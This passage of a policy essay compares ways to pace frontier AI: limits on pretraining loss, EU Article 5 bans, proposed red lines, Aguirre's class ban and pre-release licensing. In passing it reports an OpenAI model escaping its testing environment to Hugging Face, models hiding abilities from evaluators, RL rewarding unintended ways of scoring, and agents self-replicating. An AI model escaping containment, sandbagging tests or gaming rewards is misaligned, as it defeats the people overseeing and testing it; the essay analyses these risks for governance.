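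Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects efficiency gains. If a better method produces a stronger pretrained model from the same number of operations, the loss falls but the FLOP count doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writing in a personal capacity. The commenter wrote that much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers also track loss throughout pretraining and can forecast it beforehand, so a limit on loss could stop a run before the model has learned to carry out tasks on its own.

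The figures also suggest how soon a limit could start to apply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The exact rates are uncertain because the data cover only 13 models and OpenAI says the set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

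*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names, then adds others. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss value does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, the measure leaves out everything after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. The second difficulty is serious for a regulator because nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can design a pathogen or merely writes tidier code.

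The problem of comparing different companies' models looks easier to fix. Each company tests on its own code and may split text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total error of 12 on a text, the one that splits it into 10 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, while the one that splits it into 8 has a loss of 1.5, even though it predicts the text equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. Evaluators can correct for differences in tokens by dividing the total error by the length of the text, and can use writing published after the models were trained so that no model has seen it.

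### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it does not reflect gains from RL, developers can change the number without changing what the model can do, and a limit would push developers to rely more on RL.

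His data are mainly relevant to the first drawback. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports Kaplan's figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal capability index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores on the research organisation's own public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
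|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

The three Sonnets improved by 10 points with hardly any change in loss. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. The strongest evidence against a limit based on loss alone is the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, because a limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. The gap between them on Epoch AI's index equals about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Anthropic competes with OpenAI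 and chose the examples, but Epoch AI's scores agree closely with Anthropic's.

OpenAI's full series of models supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed nearly everything else OpenAI built until the end of 2025. It would have been much more restrictive in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again. So the measure has some use, but how much it restrains developers depends on which stage of training they are improving.

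Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the second drawback. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes the loss infinite. The model would then look weak enough to pass any limit. An auditor would catch this trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary engineering. For example, a company might train a model to predict several tokens together, or include data that happens to worsen its score. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden abilities.

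The third drawback Kaplan predicts is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more into RL, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. RL rewards a model for scoring well, and the model can learn to do so in ways its developers did not intend. Kaplan has no measurement of how far a limit would shift effort. By Lambert's estimate, companies have already moved a long way toward RL without a limit, so imposing one would strengthen an existing trend. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent recursive self-improvement.

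### How much a limit on loss would miss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to quantify the first drawback using open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure. It fits a line to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. About 52% of the progress therefore occurred without any improvement in predicting text, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

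If that carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over. The models he studied come from a period when companies were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit they would move staff and chips to RL, so the remaining progress could be faster than he estimates. It could also be slower, if RL needs better pretrained models to build on.

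Halving the speed of development may still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss for this reason, provided that a third party judges compliance, although they prefer other ways of slowing development. They argue that leaving out later training makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, and that an agreed standard could add further measures over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they could not apply at full scale while the limit held. Companies could then catch up very quickly once someone lifted or broke it.

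### Using several measures

Kaplan would track three things together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate more directly to his fear of recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He offers to share data with OpenAI and supports embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with much the same access as its employees. He concedes that the evidence is preliminary and that there is no mature science of alignment yet.

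Four days earlier, Don't Worry About the Vase had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan's list partly answers that complaint, but all three quantities would need an agreed test and an agreed level to serve as thresholds. The speed of research is especially awkward to use because the records that show it belong to the company the rule is supposed to restrain.

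The measures' weaknesses only partly overlap, which is a good reason to use them in sequence. Regulators can first use a threshold on compute or loss to decide, early and with little effort, which models must be tested. The threshold should be fairly low, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, while a missed model goes unexamined. Regulators can then use the test results to decide what the developer may do with the model. The EU's rule already works partly like this, because a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that it does not pose systemic risk. Small specialised models would still fall below the threshold, so biological models need a separate, lower one.

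| Measure | How early it applies | How hard it is to game | How well it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly hard, if the rule counts every stage | Loosely, and less well as methods improve |
| Company revenue | Before training | Hard, if the rule counts affiliates | Poorly |
| Training cost | Before training, from a budget | Moderately hard; falling prices also erode it | Poorly |
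| Pretraining loss | During pretraining; forecasts come earlier | Easy without auditors | Moderately, but it misses RL and reasoning at the time of use |
| General capability index | After most of the training | Moderately hard, if the questions stay secret | Fairly well overall, but it does not identify a particular danger |
| Test of a dangerous ability | After most of the training | Hard if evaluators have full access, unless the model hides its ability | Best for the danger tested, not at all for others |
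| Speed-up of AI research | Only once AI is doing the work | Easy without access to company records | Well for recursive self-improvement, poorly for misuse |

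## Banning particular systems and uses

A partial ban forbids something outright, whatever its benefits, without restricting the rest of AI, whereas the thresholds above mostly determine which developers take on extra duties. Lawmakers can ban a use, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour; an ability, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers without permission; or a class of system, such as AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous.

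For any of these bans to work in practice, lawmakers have to define the banned system or use before it exists, someone has to be able to detect violations, and authorities have to be able to penalize the violators.

### Banned uses in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most developed list of banned uses. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) lists the eight original bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025. They forbid:

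- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or people in hardship
- social scoring that leads to disproportionately bad treatment
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and education
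- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identifying people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement

The European Commission's first draft contained only four of these bans, covering manipulation, vulnerable groups, social scoring and live identification, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other child sexual abuse material.

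Some of the bans have exceptions. According to the compliance website SAIG, police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of serious crime, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific threat to life, and to find people suspected of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Uses are fairly easy to define in advance, because the definition can describe what people do with a system without mentioning how it works. Lawmakers could forbid emotion recognition in schools without knowing anything about the next generation of models. Phrases such as "significant harm" still leave much open to dispute in court.

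Breaches of some bans are harder to detect than breaches of others. A company that sells fake nude images has to advertise to find customers, but an employer who scores staff from webcam video has reason to hide it, and a worker who loses a promotion because of the score may never find out why.

Penalties can reach foreign companies. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that giving European customers access through the internet counts as placing a system on the market, even if the servers and the developer are elsewhere. Article 5 does not stop anyone from building a model, because training is not one of the listed activities.

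The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €3.5 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. The limit is lowest for the kind of small firm that might run a nudification app, and an anonymous operator abroad may never pay.

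Regulators appear to have issued no fines under Article 5 by early December 2026. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations over sexualised AI images such as those made with Grok, the chatbot on X. They had to rely on other laws because the new ban did not yet apply. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case about events inside AI companies, which Article 5 does not list. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over frontier models only on 2 August, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates them.

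### Banning one use of a general-purpose model

A model that can generate images of people can usually generate nude ones, so banning every system with that ability would ban most image generators. The 2026 amendment avoids this by prohibiting the sale or release of a system in only two situations. The first is when the provider intends the system to make the forbidden material. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse.

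Suppose two companies offer similar image generators. One filters requests and outputs, and repairs the filter when a user reports a way around it. The other has no filter, so a user can get a fake nude of a named classmate just by asking. The second company breaks the law, but the first probably doesn't, even if a determined user occasionally gets around its filter. A company that published its model's weights might also have a defence if users had to retrain it before it would produce the material.

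For a general-purpose model, the ban works mainly as a duty to install safeguards. That is sensible, but it is much closer to a conditional rule than the word "ban" suggests. Regulators will have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and the answer will change as filters and ways around them improve.

Users break the rule only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a "deployer" also leaves out people acting purely privately, so criminal law, rather than the Act, applies to a teenager who makes such an image at home.

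To find out whether a model will generate child abuse material, a tester may have to make it do so, which would normally be a crime. The amendment's ban allows such testing where national law recognises a defence for it. Any ban on dangerous outputs needs a similar exemption, or developers will have no legal way to check whether they comply.

### Red lines on abilities

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on limits that no AI system or user may cross. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of limits, but it gives examples of two types.

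Its examples of forbidden uses overlap with Article 5 and extend to areas the EU does not regulate, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or letting weapons kill without meaningful human control. Its other examples concern what a system can do. States would forbid deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. They would also forbid developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

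These abilities are harder to define than uses. Nearly every developer now uses AI to improve AI, so a rule would have to state how much improvement is "significant" and whether an engineer's general approval of a project counts as authorisation. One of the campaign's examples forbids the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on the defenders, so an unchanged model could go from lawful to unlawful if software companies became slower at issuing repairs.

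Detection depends on testing, which requires a model that already exists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This gives the work to developers, who have the best access to the model. But nobody can currently prove that a frontier model lacks an ability, so requiring proof would in effect ban all frontier models. If regulators accepted ordinary test results instead, they would miss some breaches.

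In July 2026, an OpenAI model crossed a proposed red line that no law enforces. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described AI that escapes its testing environment as "too powerful". OpenAI had already confirmed that one of its models had escaped and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen US state attorneys general responded by demanding that evidence be preserved. Their demand may lead to a case under existing law, but no authority had the power to ban the model itself.

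The campaign proposes a treaty that states would write into national law, with licences, audits and severe penalties, plus an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the meantime, companies set their own limits. In its safety framework, for example, OpenAI promises to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Such a refusal can limit the use of one company's models, but the customer can go to another supplier.

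### The end-of-2026 target

The campaign wanted an international agreement to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. But its suggested timetable, even if met in full, would only have started negotiations by then. States would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February, a UN meeting in Geneva would set out a clearer list in July, and a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing governments would open negotiations by December.

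The organisers report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They also say the same six concerns came up independently at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This suggests that a list of topics would be easy to agree on, but it gives little indication of whether governments would accept the same definitions or allow inspectors into their laboratories.

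President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His deadline is almost a year after the campaign's. He was also still calling for negotiations to begin on an autonomous weapons treaty (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

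No agreement had been reached by early December, and the target could not be met in the less than four weeks that remained. The closest existing example is a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. It is narrow and has no inspection system, but it shows that rivals can agree on a limit when neither wants to break it.

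### Closing off one class of system

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. He reads AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, as these three properties. He would not ban a list of uses or a list of abilities.

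A ban on AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would still allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable. A powerful model that answers questions on any subject may be "passive", meaning largely unable to act on its own. Supporters of such tool-like AI hope it will provide most of the benefits of advanced AI, such as better medicines and scientific discoveries, while people continue to choose the goals and take the actions.

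Aguirre would enforce the boundary mainly through liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, paying for harm even if they were not careless. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company involved. If an agent built from one firm's model, another's software and a third's servers caused €100 million of damage, the victim could recover it all from the model's developer, who would then have to seek contributions from the other two. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by making a "safety case", a documented argument that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

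The threat of damages would not be enough for the worst harms, since a bankrupt company cannot compensate a whole society. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for large-scale public risks, but he wants it in place quickly while governments build a licensing system. Judges could also order dangerous work to stop before it caused any harm.

Two limits on computing would back up these rules. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The total limit is twenty times what Heron would need. The speed limit is also generous. At the 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token used earlier for a model with 400 billion parameters, it would permit 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Aguirre presents the limits as a barrier to runaway superintelligence and accepts that they would probably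 not prevent a dangerous AGI unless they were quite low. Preventing one therefore depends on the rules about autonomy, generality and intelligence, which are much harder to measure than computation.

The caps would also weaken over time, like any threshold on compute. Aguirre cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models became more efficient at that rate, a system that needed 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would need about 6 × 10²⁵ three years later. He also expects cheaper hardware to make enforcement harder, because the same computing power would fit into smaller and smaller clusters.

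This plan defines its limits on computing clearly, but not the three properties, because each comes in degrees. Inspectors could detect a breach of the computing caps more easily than a breach of the autonomy rule, because they could not tell from the chips whether a person approved what a model did. The penalty would deter established companies with assets to lose more than a well-hidden group or a government.

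### A research agent under human approval

Suppose a drug company uses Heron as a research agent. It reads papers, designs experiments, writes software and orders materials, but a scientist must approve each action. Heron is clearly general and capable. Needing approval seems to make it less autonomous, though it could work perfectly well without the scientist.

That matters under Aguirre's plan, because his exemption for passive systems covers those largely incapable of independent action, whereas Heron is capable of it but restrained. The company would probably have to argue instead that its controls are reliable, which would depend on how much time the scientist has to review each action. If Heron proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, but if it proposes 4,000, she has about seven seconds and her approval becomes a formality.

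If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and Heron makes 400 proposals a day over 250 working days, it makes 10 harmful proposals a year. A careful reviewer who misses a tenth of them lets one through. At 4,000 proposals a day, 100 a year are harmful, and a hurried reviewer who misses half lets 50 through. The model and the written approval rule are the same in both cases. A regulator could estimate the difference by planting harmful proposals and counting how many the reviewer stops, which would be better evidence than the company's description of its procedures.

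The table shows how small changes to the agent would affect its treatment under each approach, assuming governments adopted the campaign's examples as law.

| Version of the agent | Article 5 | Global Call's examples | Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist reviews every action carefully | Not covered | Allowed with effective safeguards | Ordinary liability if the safety case succeeds |
| Scientist approves only a monthly plan | Not covered | Allowed with effective safeguards | Probably strict liability |
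| Agent helps staff develop a biological weapon | Not covered | Forbidden | Strict liability; a judge could stop it |
| Agent retrains itself without permission | Not covered | Forbidden if the improvement is significant | Strict liability; a judge could stop it |
| Agent reads employees' emotions from webcam video | Forbidden | Not covered | No special rule for this use |

### Combinations, secrecy and lost benefits

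Critics of class bans point out that people can build a banned system from permitted parts. A passive model answers questions, and an ordinary program can carry out instructions. A short script that sends the model's answers to the program, and the results back to the model, turns the two into an agent, even though neither supplier has built anything autonomous.

Aguirre partly anticipates this. His speed limit applies to connected networks and software as one system, and joint liability covers everyone in the chain. But if the developer of a passive model is liable for whatever strangers connect to it, the exemption for passive models protects developers much less. A fairer rule would probably consider whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented the connection, as the EU's nudification ban does. A company that hosts its model can watch for such use and close accounts, but a company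 that publishes the weights cannot. Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model.

Exempting systems because they are narrow is also a problem. A system that knows only virology is narrow and may be passive, yet it could be more dangerous than a general assistant. Aguirre suggests putting such systems in a stricter tier. That is reasonable, but it means the three properties alone do not determine which systems are dangerous, so regulators would also need a list of hazardous subjects.

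Another objection is that a ban will drive forbidden work into secret laboratories or permissive countries. The campaign for red lines cites the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate, but the Soviet Union joined that treaty and ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. The treaty has no inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

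Aguirre agrees that a developer can usually escape a national ban on development by moving. He wants China and the United States to agree on limits, and argues that enforcement would need only a handful of companies to cooperate, because one firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another makes most of the chips. This argument is strong for huge training runs but weak for a small biological model, or for someone who removes the approval step from an agent already running on legal hardware.

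Aguirre's rule would sacrifice more benefits today than when he wrote. Developers now sell general agents that can work alone for long periods, so a strict version of the rule would restrict products that businesses already use, as well as future ones. A human check on every action would make many of them slower and more expensive, putting companies that kept the check at a disadvantage against any that did not. Aguirre argues that good regulation changes the direction of innovation, not its amount, and that high liability would encourage companies to develop safer designs. This may be true of medical research, where a scientist's review takes little time compared with a trial, but it is less convincing for defence against automated hacking, where waiting for a person could let the attacker win.

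### Whether partial bans come too late

People who want a full halt object that most partial bans start to work only after someone has built the dangerous system. A red line on self-replication may be useless if the first clear evidence of a breach is a model that has already copied itself beyond anyone's control. Fines work only if a court can still collect them. The EU adopted its new bans after the images they forbid had already spread, and waiting for evidence of harm in this way is tolerable for some harms but not for extinction.

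Aguirre accepts much of this. He warns that once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. He criticises the EU's AI Act because it restricts the deployment of AGI or superintelligence in Europe but does not prevent anyone from developing them, and because it exempts military AI. He would endorse *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would put all frontier development under a single international body, though he thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

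The objection that Aguirre's measures would act too late applies less to his compute caps than to his liability rules, because a cap can stop a training run before the model exists. He and advocates of a halt therefore disagree largely about where to set the cap. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre's is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, and would have stopped no model that existed when he proposed it. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce AGI, his cap will not prevent it, and prevention will depend on whether developers fear liability enough to stop.

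Supporters of partial bans can reply that a halt protects no one unless governments adopt it. By Aguirre's count, the AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, but the nudification ban, which has a defined offence and large fines, took effect less than five months after its adoption in July 2026. Governments seem able to act fairly quickly against a specific harm that voters can see. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for action against a harm that nobody has yet experienced, and Trump's speech at the UN suggests that the United States, which has the leading developers, would refuse even much milder international limits.

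## Testing and permission before release

A government that cannot list every dangerous system in advance can examine each powerful model before its developer releases it, and decide whether to permit the release based on what the finished model can do. Examination takes time, though, and requires people who are competent and independent enough to run the tests and judge the results.

### From designation to appeal

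Suppose Heron's developer has finished training and wants to sell access. An authority first designates Heron as a model that needs review, because of its training compute or its score on a test. The company then submits evidence, including its own test results, a description of its safeguards and an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. Outside evaluators check this evidence with their own tests. They need a version without safeguards to learn what Heron could do if somebody removed them. They also need the version the company plans to sell, to learn how hard it would be to remove the safeguards.

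An official then decides, and could let the company sell Heron from its own servers on condition that it filters virology questions, reserves the hacking abilities for vetted customers and doesn't publish the weights. These conditions make sense only for the model the evaluators tested, so the company should have to seek permission again if it retrains Heron or gives it powerful new tools. If the company thinks the decision is wrong, it can appeal to a court or another independent body. The appeal has to be fast, because rivals may overtake a frontier model within months.

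Few actual schemes include all these steps, and people use "licensing" loosely for very different powers. Under a duty to disclose, the developer reports what it knows and nobody else has to examine the model. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one such proposal, an American bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Under a duty to be tested, an outsider examines the model, but the developer can release it whatever the outsider finds. A power to block lets an authority stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. Under a licence, the developer can't release the model until the authority approves.

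The difference between a power to block and a licence matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 2,000, releasing a model is worthwhile if the chance that it is unsafe is below 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. Suppose the evaluators can say only that the chance that Heron is unsafe is between 1% and 10%. Under a licence, the developer must show that the chance is below 4.8% and cannot, so Heron stays off the market. Under a power to block, the government must show that it is above 4.8% and cannot, so Heron goes on sale. Evidence about frontier models is often this vague, so the burden of proof may affect more releases than the wording of the safety standard.

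### Early proposals and California's veto

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an influential early case for such a regime in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what companies were building, and enforcement powers that might include licensing.

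*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) considered what a licence could cover. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering the model to customers. A licence for release alone would come too late if another country had already stolen the weights from a badly protected data centre. Smith also warned that sprawling rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies, and that the federal government lacked experts in machine learning. He considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible regulators, and thought that speed might be the most important quality in a regulator.

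Several American proposals called for a new government body. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviewed a model bill that would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers. A bill in the U.S. Congress would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing, but neither bill became law.

California came closer with SB 1047, which passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down, but it would not have needed a licence. It would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. According to the bill's summary on LegiPlex,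 a database of legislation, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from January 2026. The state's attorney general could have demanded the unredacted audit report.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could create false confidence about smaller models. The first objection fits a model that approves loans better than one that explains how to make a virus, because the virus is just as dangerous wherever the advice came from. The second objection was stronger. LawAI, a legal research institute, later told California's working group on frontier models that the final bill had almost no mechanism for updating its rules, so a threshold that proved too high or too low would probably have stayed in place.

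Anthropic had doubts about SB 1047. In a 2024 letter, which a commenter quoted in the forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the company asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, without prescribing precautions in advance. Its position has since changed considerably.

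### The European Union's duties

The EU already places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under a voluntary code of practice, a developer can show that it meets these duties by sending the European Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, usually with evidence from outside evaluators.

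Developers can sell such a model without a licence from the Commission. The Commission can, however, demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or make the developer withdraw it, though the developer can challenge such an order in the EU's courts. These powers reinforce the developer's duty to test, but the Commission will usually learn of a problem from the company's own report. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, too few to repeat many developers' tests.

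The duty to report incidents also has a gap. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas the duty applies to the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reading the definition literally could defeat its purpose, which is to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know. It says EU courts normally consider a law's objectives and context as well as its wording. That is probably right, but a company that wants to keep an incident quiet can rely on the literal reading until a court rules.

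### A voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These might include banks, hospitals or utilities that need to repair their software before attackers can use the model. Developers and officials can choose the partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

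According to the Federal Register text, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This part gives agencies no power to delay a release if they find something alarming on the 29th day. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company cannot use it to appeal its model's designation.

A voluntary scheme does not cover developers who decline to join, and a developer with a troubling model has more reason to decline than one with a safe model. But the few companies that build the most capable American models want good relations with a government that buys AI and could regulate them. Foreign developers who publish their weights have much less to gain from joining. The Congressional Research Service adds that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks, that participants may face probing questions about their training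 data and test results, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract hackers.

Companies may also doubt they are free to refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. If this is right, participation should be high, but developers bear the burdens of a licence without its usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and an appeal.

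Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, since the preview had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. According to Conner, outsiders in October could not find out basic facts, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

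Officials can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but not who qualifies for review, how long it takes or how a company applies. Leaving out open-source developers is particularly hard to defend. Review before release matters most for them, because nobody can recall published weights. They also need to know the rules before they spend money on training, or a rival that saw the framework in August will have a head start.

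### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Dario Amodei asked for stronger rules eight days after Trump signed the order. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it.

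Quartz (2026) reports that the threshold in Anthropic's accompanying framework is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the framework would cover Heron. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government authorisation and inspection. Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and would allow models to be blocked only because of the four dangers. If AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he would accept stricter measures.

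He had not asked for this sooner, he writes, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has the same problem, in that unimportant requirements can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are left out. By June 2026 he thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had proved the danger was real. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

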